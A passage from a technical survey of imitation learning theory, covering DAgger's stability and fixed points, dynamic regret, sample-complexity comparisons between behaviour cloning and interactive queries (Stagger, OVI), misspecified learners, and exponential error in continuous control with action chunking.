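The bound assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With a fixed number of samples, m, a further error of order 1/m remains no matter how long training runs. Trying to pick the best policy with m samples per round gives about the same error, so keeping the last policy avoids the selection step but does not improve accuracy. Collecting more samples in later rounds removes the remaining error, but the total excess loss then falls no faster than about 1/N.

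### Restoring stability

Since θ is a ratio, we can lower it by making the states less sensitive to the policy or by making the loss more curved. Cheng and Boots analyse a method of each kind.

Letting the teacher keep some control makes the visited states less sensitive to the learner. If the teacher acts with probability β at each step, it controls the whole rollout with probability β^T, in which case the learner doesn't affect the states. The sensitivity therefore falls to at most (1 − β^T)b, and stability is guaranteed once β exceeds (1 − 1/θ)^(1/T). In a 100-step drive with θ = 2, this guarantee requires the teacher to choose more than 99.3% of the actions. Teacher control also adds 2M × min(1, Tβ) to the bound on the learner's loss when it drives alone, where M is the largest possible loss. Here it adds 2M, which makes the bound useless because the loss can't exceed M anyway. A smaller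 share of teacher control might work in practice, but this proof doesn't show that it would.

The other method adds a penalty with weight λ to every round's loss, which raises the curvature to (1 + λ)c and makes the loop stable if λ > θ − 1. One suitable penalty is the learner's disagreement with the teacher on the *teacher's* states, which amounts to mixing in ordinary demonstrations. In the two-step problem the teacher's states are all 0, so the penalty is λx² and each new policy is θ/(1 + λ) times the average of the earlier ones. With θ = 10 and λ = 19, the policies are again 1, 0.5, 0.375 and so on. The demonstrations need to keep the same weight relative to each round's new data, but a batch collected only at the start would make up a shrinking share of the pool.

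However, the guarantee is looser, because the bound on the final loss can grow by a factor of 1 + λ, or 20 in this example. The two-step problem avoids this increase only because x = 0 fits the demonstrations and is also perfect on its own states. The factor is smaller if performance on the teacher's states helps predict performance on the learner's. For instance, if a policy's loss on its own states is never more than five times its loss on the teacher's, the factor drops from 20 to about 4. A more expressive policy class also tightens the bound by lowering the loss that the factor multiplies.

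Lee, Laskey and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the penalty between rounds. It divides how far the best-fitting policy moved by how far the driving policy moved, which gives a lower estimate of θ, and uses this estimate to strengthen or weaken the penalty. They tested it in simulations they had deliberately made unstable. In one, a linear policy learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, over 100 rounds of 200 steps. When each push had a force of 2, DAgger reached costs close to the teacher's. When the force was 10, its performance swung up and down from round to round, which they call chattering. The adaptive penalty reduced the chattering for most of the ten starting positions.

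They also tested two simulated legged robots, a walker and a hopper, with controls five times the normal strength. The penalty steadied both, but the hopper travelled less far on average than it did without the penalty. A strong enough penalty will make any sequence of policies converge, but the final policy may mostly minimise the penalty and perform the task badly.

### A settled policy may not be the best one

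A *fixed point* of the loop is a policy that is best on the states it visits, so running it and retraining on those states gives the same policy back. Lee, Laskey and colleagues show that there is exactly one fixed point when θ is below 1, so the starting policy doesn't affect where the loop ends. But another policy in the class can be better than the fixed point, because retraining holds the states fixed, while the best policy minimises F(x, x), where x also determines the states.

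Suppose, for example, that a policy is a single number x, the speed of a car. In the states that a car reaches at speed y, the teacher recommends speeds that average 1 + y/2 and have a variance of y²/4, since fast driving leads to more varied situations. The learner has to choose one speed for all of them, so its mean squared error is

F(y, x) = (1 + y/2 − x)² + y²/4

Here θ is 0.5, and the fixed point is x = 2, where the labels also average 2. The loss there is 1, all from variance. A car that drives at speed 1 gets labels that average 1.5, so it disagrees with the teacher on average, but its labels vary less and its loss is only 0.5. If DAgger starts at speed 1, the next policy drives at 1.5, and later policies approach 2.

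The same gap appears in other problems where using a model changes its data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictive models that have this effect, such as classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response. It calls the fixed points of repeated retraining "performatively stable" and notes that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) can be seen as a special case. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), retraining converges to a unique stable point if the data's sensitivity to the model is less than the ratio of the loss's curvature to its smoothness constant. This closely resembles the condition θ < 1.

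Stable points can be suboptimal there too. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to methods that solve each round as though the environment were fixed. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds a regularisation term chosen so that the fixed point of retraining is optimal. Choosing such a term for DAgger would require knowing how the visited states change with the policy, and DAgger was designed to work without that knowledge.

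### Dynamic regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed policy over all rounds. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best policy for each round separately:

dynamic regret = average over i of [L_i(π_i) − lowest L_i(π) that any π achieves]

Lee, Laskey and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary and dynamic regret with a car that meets both easy stretches of road and possible collisions. Its ordinary regret can be low if it follows lanes well on average, even if it is poor at avoiding collisions. Low dynamic regret means the policies are, on average, nearly the best available for the situations they meet. For θ below 1, the bound on the last policy implies that DAgger's dynamic regret falls to zero.

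Low dynamic regret can still come with a large loss. In the two-step problem with θ = 10, suppose outputs must lie between −1 and 1. A policy that starts at 1 reaches the state 10, and the closest allowed output to 10 is 1, so the policy never changes. It is the best policy for its own states and has zero dynamic regret, but its loss is 81 in every round. The perfect policy, x = 0, is also a fixed point, but the loop never reaches it.

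*Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies online learning in which the same policy always produces the same loss function, and nearby policies produce similar ones. For convex losses, it proves that driving dynamic regret to zero is equivalent to finding a fixed point. Finding one is, in general, at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast way to find it. A grid search over all policies would work, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

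When θ is below 1, retraining on exact losses from the latest round alone multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most θ each round. At exactly 1, other efficient algorithms exist. Above 1, Cheng and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that works without further information about the direction of the response, as in the −2x example.

Several methods update the policy by small gradient steps instead of refitting it to all the data. *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning* (Lee, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) proves that such steps also converge to the fixed point when θ is below 1, the steps are small enough and the gradients are exact. When the gradients are estimated from sampled rollouts, the paper guarantees only that average dynamic regret falls as 1/√N.

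For losses that count right and wrong actions, Li and Zhang found that dynamic regret requires a policy that fits the states of one driving policy at a time, which is easier than fitting a mixture from many rounds. But they also found that, under standard computational complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm of the type they study can guarantee low dynamic regret, even with the random mixtures of policies that give low ordinary regret. The loss is linear in the mixture weights, so it has no curvature and θ isn't finite.

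### Fast average improvement

Other work asks why DAgger often improves in far fewer rounds than the older bounds suggest. Yan, Boots and Cheng (2020), in *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning*, mention an off-road driving system that learned to copy its teacher in three rounds. They replace strong convexity with the weaker assumption that the loss is convex, smooth and never negative. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the average excess loss is then at most

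1/N + √(ξ/N)

where ξ is the loss of the best single policy on the data from all rounds. If ξ is 0, the bound after 100 rounds is 0.01. If ξ is 0.04, it is 0.03, most of which comes from the second term. A more expressive policy class can therefore speed up learning as well as lower the final error.

Yan and colleagues checked this on a simulated cart and pole, using small neural networks of the same shape for the teacher and the learner. They limited the size of the learner's output weights to make it less expressive. The looser the limit, the faster the average loss fell. This also held when they trained the whole network, even though the theory covers only training the output layer.

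*Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (2018) improves the average rate to about 1/N² in some settings by learning a model of the environment and using it to predict the next round's gradient. These rates apply to the average policy, and therefore to the best one, but individual policies can still fluctuate while the average improves quickly.

### Neural networks and recent results

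Deep networks generally lack the curvature that the stability constant requires. Cheng and Boots suggest that their argument might help explain why the last policy often works well with neural networks, but they don't prove that it does.

Lavington and colleagues' constant limit on total regret, which they proved without convexity, assumes exact fits and a policy class that contains the teacher. The best policy in hindsight therefore has zero loss, and the losses of all the trained policies add up to no more than the constant. If the constant is 5, at most 50 policies can ever have a loss above 0.1. So the last policy must eventually be good, whatever the value of θ, although the bound doesn't show which rounds produce the bad policies. This argument doesn't apply to the two-step problem, because the learner there can't respond to the state as the teacher does.

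Physical stability can also provide a guarantee for the final policy. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds that policy's loss on its own trajectories, under assumptions about the system the policy controls.

Recent papers mostly leave open whether the visited states settle down. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), which uses a DAgger variant to train a fast neural controller, again guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good. Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, explicitly describe DAgger as a search for a fixed point and mix the teacher into the rollouts to keep training stable. They prove that a policy with a low loss on its own states keeps a simulated plasma under control for a long time, but they leave the convergence of the training loop to future work. Their main experiment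 uses a single DAgger round, which clearly improved on behaviour cloning but can't show whether the visited states would settle over many rounds.

### What remains unmeasured

Nobody can measure θ directly on a robot. The definition takes the worst case over all pairs of policies, including many that training would never produce, so a system with a large θ may still behave well under the policies that training does produce. An estimate from consecutive rounds has the opposite problem, since it covers only the policies that training tried. Lee, Laskey and colleagues made their estimates in simulations without randomness. On a real robot, two batches of rollouts from the same policy would give slightly different best fits, and this noise would show up in the estimate as sensitivity.

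The theory also assumes that small changes in the policy produce small changes in the visited states. Lee, Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some systems with discontinuous dynamics. A walking robot is a likely example, because a slightly lower step can hit an obstacle that a higher one would clear. For neural networks, the distance between policies is also hard to interpret, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

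Measuring how much performance varies between rounds is easier, but papers rarely report it. One exception is *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), which compares several planning programs as teachers. Consecutive policies varied least when the teacher planned with a two-stage stochastic model, which allows for uncertainty about the future. The teacher's labels are part of F, so changing the teacher can change how steady the loop is even on the same task.

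## Proofs comparing relabelled rollouts with plain demonstrations

DAgger needs a teacher to label new states in every round, while behaviour cloning needs only recorded demonstrations. The T²ε bound for behaviour cloning may not justify this extra work, because it takes the policy's error rate ε as given. It doesn't show how small ε becomes with a given number of demonstrations, or whether another method could learn a better policy from the same demonstrations.

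### When the learner has to learn every state separately

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked how close any method can come to the teacher's performance with N rollouts' worth of teaching. They studied the *tabular* setting, in which there are |S| states and knowing the right action in one state, or at one time step, doesn't help predict the right action in another.

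Behaviour cloning's excess cost is then at most of order |S|T²/N. At each step, the learner has a chance of order |S|/N of being in a state that no demonstration reached. Over T steps these chances add up to about T|S|/N, and a wrong guess in such a state can raise the cost of every remaining step, which gives the second factor of T.

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example of quadratic growth couldn't show whether another method would do better. It assumes a learner that makes mistakes at a fixed rate, but cloning solves the problem perfectly after one demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues built a harder family of problems, with a bad state that earns no reward and that even the teacher can't leave. Every method, including those that run their own policy and query the teacher along the way, loses on the order of |S|T²/N on some problem in this family, so DAgger is no better than cloning in the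 worst case.

Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) gave the teacher a single recovery action, among at least T possible actions, that leads out of the bad state. The recovery cost μ is now small, because a teacher who landed there would leave at once. But the teacher never lands there, so no demonstration shows the recovery action. A learner with only demonstrations has to guess it, and its excess cost is still of order |S|T²/N. A learner that runs its own policy can fall into the bad state, ask the teacher for the recovery action, and use it from then on. Its excess cost is of order μ|S|T/N, which they prove is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

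The 2020 paper also covers a learner that has demonstrations and an exact model of how the environment responds to actions, but cannot query the teacher. The method for this case, MIMIC-MD, copies the teacher wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that make the learner's simulated rollouts resemble the demonstrations as a whole. The table compares the four cases for T = 100, 50 states and N = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

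| What the learner gets | Excess cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | \|S\|T²/N | 50 |
| Queries on its own rollouts, no limit on μ | \|S\|T²/N | 50 |
| Queries on its own rollouts, μ = 2 | μ\|S\|T/N | 1 |
| Demonstrations and an exact model | \|S\|T^(3/2)/N | 5 |

A learner that can't query the expert can therefore avoid quadratic growth in error if it has a good simulator. It needs one to do so when the expert's action at each state and time step is unrelated to its actions at the others.

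### Counting whole rollouts

Most real policies share parameters across steps. A steering network uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns on one bend affects what it does on the next. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the teacher follows the same linear rule with d parameters at every step, demonstrations alone give an excess cost of order dT/N. Each demonstration supplies T examples of a single rule, so the error rate per step is about T times lower, which cancels one factor of T in the T²ε bound.

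Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, extended this to general policy classes. They analysed behaviour cloning with *log loss*, which is −log p when the learner gives probability p to the teacher's action. Summed over a rollout, the loss is −log of the probability that the learner would have produced the teacher's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it amounts to fitting whole demonstrations.

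The key step is to check whether a rollout contains *any* disagreement between learner and teacher, instead of counting the steps where they disagree. Suppose the teacher is deterministic, and consider a rollout in which the two agree at every step. If the teacher's actions are executed and the learner's are only recorded, the probability of this rollout is the product of the probabilities of the environment's responses and the probabilities that the learner picks the teacher's action at each step. The product is the same if the learner's actions are executed. Summing over all such rollouts shows that the probability of complete agreement, and therefore of at least one disagreement, doesn't depend on whose actions are executed.

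The error rate per step can differ between the teacher's states and the learner's. The cloned policy that steers wrongly once it reaches the edge of the lane had an error rate of 0.001 on the teacher's states and 0.049 on its own. But the chance that a 100-step rollout contains at least one disagreement is 9.5% whether the teacher or the learner is driving, so we can measure this chance from demonstrations alone.

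Much of this literature counts reward instead of cost, so let R be the largest total reward that a rollout can earn. Rollouts without a disagreement earn exactly what the teacher would have earned, and the others lose at most R. Hence

J(teacher) − J(learner) ≤ R × (chance of any disagreement in a rollout)

where J now stands for expected total reward.

It remains to bound that chance. Suppose the class contains 1,000 deterministic policies, one of them the teacher's. A policy that disagrees with the teacher somewhere in 1% of rollouts has a chance of 0.99^2,000, about two in a billion, of agreeing with all of 2,000 demonstrations. Even with 1,000 candidates, it is very unlikely that any policy this bad survives, and the length of the rollouts doesn't enter the calculation. For policies that may also act at random, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs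 at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the general result, which implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

chance of any disagreement ≤ 2 ln(B/δ) / N

where B is the number of policies in the class. With B = 1,000, N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1%.

The loss grows linearly with T if each step earns up to 1, because R then equals T, but it doesn't grow with T if the only reward is 1 for finishing the task. The quadratic tabular result also fits the formula. A table with a separate entry for every state and step allows |A|^(|S|T) policies, where |A| is the number of actions, so ln B also contains a factor of T.

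Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method has a better guarantee across all policy classes when measured by the number of rollouts the teacher must label. Queries can still help in particular cases, such as the tabular problems with a small μ.

Their experiments used Walker2d (a two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo), the Atari game Beamrider, and an artificial language of matched brackets. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, cite the work for the finding that MuJoCo tasks are not very sensitive to the horizon. That agrees with the theory, although it doesn't rule out steeper growth in tasks where a first mistake does more damage. The bracket language is closer to such a task. One wrong closing bracket makes the whole sequence invalid and can't be repaired afterwards, so μ is as large as the reward for a valid sequence. The earlier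 bounds guarantee no benefit from queries there either.

### Paying by the label

Li and Zhang accept this result but object to measuring the teacher's work in whole rollouts. If a teacher has to label all 1,000 states of a rollout, many of the labels may add little to the others, so Li and Zhang count labelled states instead.

Their algorithm, Stagger, is a version of DAgger that uses one label per round. It runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the rollout, gets the teacher's action for that state, and updates immediately. The version they analyse chooses actions using a weighted random mixture of policies, as in their 2022 paper, and lowers the weight of policies that gave the teacher's action a low probability. At the end, it picks one round at random and returns that round's mixture. Labelling a full rollout before updating would delay the feedback, which in their analysis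 increases the number of labels needed by another factor of T.

For a deterministic teacher that the class contains, Stagger's loss after n labels is at most

μT × (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n

To compare this with cloning, let an interactive label cost C times as much as one state of an ordinary demonstration. The money for n interactive labels then buys Cn/T demonstrations, and cloning's bound is of order RT ln B/(Cn). The ratio of the two bounds is

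R / (Cμ)

Consider a task with T = 1,000, a total reward of up to 1,000, μ = 5, C = 10 and ln B = 10. Here 10,000 interactive labels cost as much as 100 full demonstrations. With that budget, Stagger's bound is a loss of 5 × 1,000 × 10 / 10,000 = 5, while cloning's is 1,000 × 10 / 100 = 100. Up to constants, Stagger's bound is a twentieth of cloning's, and the two would be equal at C = 200.

The advantage disappears if the only reward is 1 for success and a single wrong action can cause failure. Then R and μ are both 1 and the ratio is 1/C, so cloning has the better bound whenever interactive labels cost more.

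Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four MuJoCo tasks with 1,000 steps each, using trained neural networks as teachers. When both kinds of label cost the same, Stagger with half as many labels matched or beat cloning on several tasks, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones, Ant and Hopper. Part of the advantage may come from variety, because each of Stagger's labels comes from a new rollout, while the cloning baseline received consecutive states from the same demonstration, which are much alike. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover the continuous actions used in these experiments.

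### Starting from demonstrations

Most projects have some demonstrations before they collect corrections. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, first discards every policy that disagrees with any demonstration, then runs Stagger on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the guarantees for demonstrations alone and Stagger alone, though for policies with shared parameters the demonstration part is looser by up to a factor of T. Li and Zhang suspect a better proof could remove this factor.

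They also constructed a problem in which the combination does far better than either source alone. A car normally drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Now and then it drifts onto a safe slope, where the right action returns it to the edge and a wrong one takes it to a rest area. A car that hasn't learned to leave the rest area stays there until the end.

Behaviour cloning learns the cliff edge well, but its demonstrations never include the rest area because the teacher never goes there. It can't learn how to leave the rest area, so it has to learn the right action for nearly every state on the slope. Stagger starts with no training on the cliff edge, so its early policies fall off and collect few useful labels. Warm-Stagger learns the edge from demonstrations, so its policies survive long enough to enter the rest area by mistake, where the teacher labels the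 action that leads out.

With S states in total, cloning can still lose a constant fraction of the reward after on the order of S demonstrations, and so can Stagger after on the order of TS labels. Warm-Stagger matches the teacher with about S/T demonstrations and a constant number of queries. In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps, Warm-Stagger had a clear lead when given 800 demonstrated state-action pairs. With only 200 pairs, it first had to finish exploring the edge.

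The MuJoCo results were less dramatic. When interactive and offline labels counted equally against the budget, Warm-Stagger performed about as well as Stagger and beat it on Ant. When interactive labels counted double, a suitable mix of the two kinds did best across the four tasks. But the budgets were small, with Li and Zhang allotting 400 labels for Hopper and Ant, less than half of one 1,000-step demonstration.

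### When the teacher's values are simpler than its actions

All these bounds for shared parameters assume that the learner's policy class contains the teacher's policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show that a weaker assumption can be enough when the learner can query the teacher.

If a town has 1,000 junctions where left and right are equally quick, a teacher who always turns the same way at a given junction follows one of 2^1,000 possible policies. A learner that copies actions has to learn the teacher's habit at every junction. The teacher's *value function* is the Q_t(s, a) from the definition of μ, measured in reward instead of cost. It is the same for all these teachers because both turns are worth the same everywhere. A small network might easily represent this function but lack the capacity to store all 1,000 habits.

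Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation), uses a set of candidate value functions that includes the teacher's. It never observes rewards. Like forward training, it learns one time step at a time:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the teacher for an action in each state reached at the current step.
2. Choose the candidate value function that rates the teacher's actions highest in comparison with the learner's.
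3. Raise the learner's probability of actions that this function rates highly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the resulting policies.

By the earlier argument about hybrid drivers, the learner's total shortfall is a sum over the steps of its own rollouts. Each term is how much less the learner's action is worth than the teacher's, according to the teacher's value function. OVI is not given that function, only a set of candidates that includes it. If the learner's actions do nearly as well as the teacher's under every candidate, they also do nearly as well under the teacher's value function.

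The number of queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and does not depend on the policy class. The bound is otherwise poor because it grows as T⁵/ε⁴, where ε is now the acceptable loss of reward, so halving ε takes 16 times as many queries. A variant reduces the queries to order T³/ε² but still needs T⁵/ε⁴ rollouts. These rates assume that the maximum total reward is fixed, and they get worse if it grows with T.

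Viano and colleagues prove the matching negative result by constructing two-step problems with about X states that need only two candidate value functions, one of which is always right. Any method that uses only demonstrations still needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations to solve these problems.

A three-state version shows the difficulty. At a fork, the teacher always turns left, although turning right is equally good for a teacher who knows both roads. A learner that acts only on values has no reason to prefer either turn, so it turns right half the time and reaches a junction that no demonstration covers. Its expected loss is at least 1/4 even with unlimited demonstrations. Plain cloning would solve this small example by always turning left, but in the larger problems it has to learn the teacher's action separately for each state. OVI solves the larger problems with one query outside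 the states that the teacher visits.

Viano and colleagues then trained teachers with 64 units in each of two hidden layers on four small control tasks, and gave the learners between 2 and 64 units per layer. They gave each method either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of labelled rollouts, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 units. They also tested SPOIL, a method from *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) that estimates values from demonstrations alone. SPOIL makes the much more demanding assumption that the candidates include the value function of every policy the learner produces. It generally deteriorated faster than OVI, most clearly when balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm.

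Neither queries nor values were enough by themselves, which supports the paper's claim that they have to be used together. But the tasks were small, and the experiments used a simplified OVI that learns one policy for all time steps. The theorem doesn't apply to this version. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the method would help when a small language model learns from a large one.

### Learners that can't copy the teacher

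OVI replaces one realizability assumption with another, and in practice both may fail. This is the main case the theory leaves unresolved. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car that can't recognise a traffic officer's hand signals and robots whose bodies can't reproduce a person's movements. More data doesn't help with either problem.

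Cloning with log loss loses its guarantee when no policy in the class matches the teacher exactly. One reason is that log loss is infinite if the learner gives probability 0 to something the teacher did. A policy that is right in 999 rollouts out of 1,000, but rules out the teacher's action in the last one, therefore scores worse than a policy that is mediocre everywhere and rules nothing out. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the problem remains even when no policy in the class gives extreme probabilities. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the teacher's distributions over whole rollouts, which is 0 when the two are identical. If the best policy in the class is at a distance of 0.001, log loss can select one whose distance is about T times larger in a task of T steps, or about 0.1 for 100 steps.

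A different estimator keeps this factor constant for any T, so the demonstrations contain enough information. But it requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, and no practical method is likely to match it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor much below a power of T, even for simple sequence models. They also prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step must have a factor of order T. This includes the objectives that online imitation methods such as DAgger use, so collecting labels on the learner's own rollouts doesn't remove the barrier.

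The barrier is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns how closely the learner reproduces the teacher's rollouts. OVI's learner in the town of equal turns would reproduce them poorly but lose no reward. DAgger's original bound, μT(ε_N + γ_N), limits the loss of reward directly and also doesn't require realizability. A small μ keeps that loss low even if the learner often takes a different route from the teacher. However, ε_N, the error of the best single policy on the pooled data, may be large, and it is difficult to find an efficient algorithm with low regret γ_N.

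In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) extended efficient regret guarantees beyond the few special policy classes covered by their earlier random mixtures. Their new algorithm, MFTPL-P, works for any finite class if a program can find the policy with the fewest errors on a given dataset. It trains an ensemble, fitting each member to the teacher's labels plus random extra examples, which stop the policies from overreacting to the latest round. These examples come from a *covering distribution* over states, and the proof requires that no policy visits any state more than a fixed number of times as often as this distribution samples it.

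That is a strong requirement for a long task, because someone has to know in advance roughly where every possible policy might go. A simpler variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, keeps the ensemble and drops the covering distribution. Both MFTPL-P and Bootstrap-DAgger did better than DAgger and cloning on several continuous control tasks, though the guarantee covers only MFTPL-P with discrete actions. Neither algorithm can lower ε_N.

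Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that can't avoid all mistakes should find out which ones are serious. It can't learn this from demonstrations alone, because they don't include the consequences of its mistakes. Their method uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the demonstrations, and the learner then practises using that reward, without querying the teacher.

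To save time, such methods usually start each practice run from a state in a demonstration. If the learner can't match the teacher, those states may be the wrong places to practise. A humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. The narrow road in Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe paper poses the same problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to add starting states that a good policy within the learner's abilities would visit. These could come from imperfect robot demonstrations, for example.

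*Learning When to Stop* (2026) takes another approach, studying policies that may halt a rollout instead of guessing. When the policy class doesn't contain the teacher, the method accepts a few unnecessary stops on familiar states in exchange for fewer late stops on unfamiliar ones, and its guarantee worsens gradually with the error of the best policy in the class. The method suits a robot that can safely stand still, but not a car in fast traffic.

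### What the bounds leave out in practice

The factor of 20 in the Stagger example compares two upper bounds. Either method may do much better than its bound, so the actual difference could be larger, smaller or reversed. The lower bounds only show that some hard problems exist, such as a bad state with one hidden recovery action among 100. In a real car, steering back from the edge of the lane resembles the steering the driver already does near the middle, so a network may partly learn it from demonstrations.

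The size of the policy class is also a poor guide to how many demonstrations a neural network needs. Pomerleau's network learned to steer a van in about five minutes. But one million 32-bit parameters allow up to 2^32,000,000 policies, so ln B is about 22 million. The log-loss bound would then require more than four billion demonstrations to limit the chance of a disagreement to 1%.

μ is also hard to determine. Because it is a worst case, a single cliff on the map can make it as large as T, even if no trained policy ever goes near the cliff. Anyone who wanted to choose between demonstrations and queries by computing R/(Cμ) would have to guess μ and measure C with their own teachers.

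Li and Zhang's comparison also leaves out the time needed to run rollouts. In the example, 10,000 labels require 10,000 rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. This may take minutes in a simulator, but a robot that makes 20 decisions per second would need up to 139 hours, with someone present to deal with falls.

Finally, the argument that counts disagreements works only when the learner's actions can match the teacher's exactly. A learner that outputs a steering angle will almost never do so, which means nearly every rollout contains a disagreement and the bound is useless. In some tasks with continuous actions like this, a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the horizon.

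## Continuous control: exponential error and what prevents it

When actions are continuous, more demonstrations may not make a learner more likely to match the teacher exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example where the teacher's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. After n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the teacher's action on average, but in the worst case it almost never matches that action exactly.

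Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can grow during a rollout. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that cloning rounded actions works if the system is stable and the teacher's policy is smooth. Success with continuous actions therefore depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

### A factor that demonstrations hide

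Suppose the state is a single number x, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the next state is 1.2x + u, where u is the action. If nobody steers, the deviation grows by 20% a step. The teacher chooses u = −0.7x, which halves the deviation at every step. A learner that chooses u = −0.1x multiplies it by 1.1. From an initial deviation of 0.001, the teacher's deviation is below a millionth after ten steps, while the learner's reaches about 13.8 after 100.

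Demonstrations that stay within 0.001 of the centre would barely show the difference between the two rules, which is at most 0.0006 there. If the recorded actions contain random errors of about 0.01, estimating the teacher's factor to within 0.1 takes about 10,000 records at x = 0.001, while a single label at x = 1 gives it to within 0.01.

DAgger gets such a label automatically when the learner's deviation passes 1 at step 73 and the teacher labels that state −0.7. One label is enough because the teacher's rule is a straight line. A curved rule would need labels at several distances.

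The earlier argument about hybrid drivers also works here if we replace the chance of a disagreement with the size of the action error. Suppose the cost of each step is |x|. If the learner makes an action error of size e and the teacher then takes over, the error adds at most e + e/2 + e/4 + … = 2e to the total cost. The learner's extra cost is therefore at most twice the sum of its action errors on the states it visits.

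### Stable systems can diverge too

The car in this example drifts away if nobody steers. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning error can also grow exponentially in systems that settle down by themselves. They call a system stable if the effect of a disturbance after k steps is at most Cρ^k times the size of the disturbance, for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. The systems in their proof are stable in this sense both without feedback and with the teacher in control. The teacher is smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise, but the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions.

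The core of the proof is a state with two coordinates, where the demonstrations near the origin show only the second one moving. Two different systems fit these demonstrations equally well. One of them is stable without feedback only because the second coordinate pulls the first one back, and copying the teacher's response to the second coordinate cancels this pull. With one choice of constants, each step then multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by

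1.4 + a in one system, and −0.9 + a in the other,

where a is the learner's response to the first coordinate. One teacher uses a = −1.4 and the other a = 0.9, and each removes the deviation in a single step. The learner can't tell which teacher it has. Its best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes deviations grow by 15% a step in both systems. The first small deviation comes from another region, where the teacher's rule is too complicated to learn exactly from a finite number of demonstrations.

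Let ε be the error on the teacher's states that a good learner can reach with the available demonstrations. In at least one system of the family, the learner's extra cost is then at least a constant times

min(1.05^T × ε, a ceiling set by the smoothness of the learner's policy)

The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

This theorem applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state. The policy may add random noise if the noise has the same distribution in every state. The theorem therefore covers reinforcement learning from recorded data as well as cloning, even if the method is given the cost function. A learner that was also given the system's dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system.

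Other kinds of policy can sometimes avoid exponential error. A policy with memory, for example, could use the change in a deviation over one step to identify which system it is controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard stable systems. During training with ordinary cloning, validation loss fell but rollouts got worse. Random actions eventually beat every learned policy, because the system damped their effects. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing several actions at a time improved it further.

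If the system is unstable without feedback, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case, whatever policy it returns. The extra cost is then at least of order min(2^T × ε, 1), even though the teacher keeps the system stable. The proof requires a state with many coordinates (at least 43 for a 100-step task), and exponential error is avoidable in some one-dimensional problems. The theorem doesn't cover DAgger, whose learner gets labels in the directions it drifts. In the two-coordinate problem, one label away from the second axis would reveal a.

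### Committing to several actions

In *action chunking*, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before the next observation, so the robot doesn't respond to new information in the meantime. This helps in the stable systems above because the learner's own reactions cause the divergence, and a longer chunk gives the system time to damp a deviation before the learner reacts to it. Suppose the system shrinks deviations to 0.8 of their size at each step, and the learner's reaction can enlarge them fivefold. After eight steps without feedback, a deviation is at most 5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.84 of its earlier size. With seven steps, the factor is 1.05, so deviations can grow.

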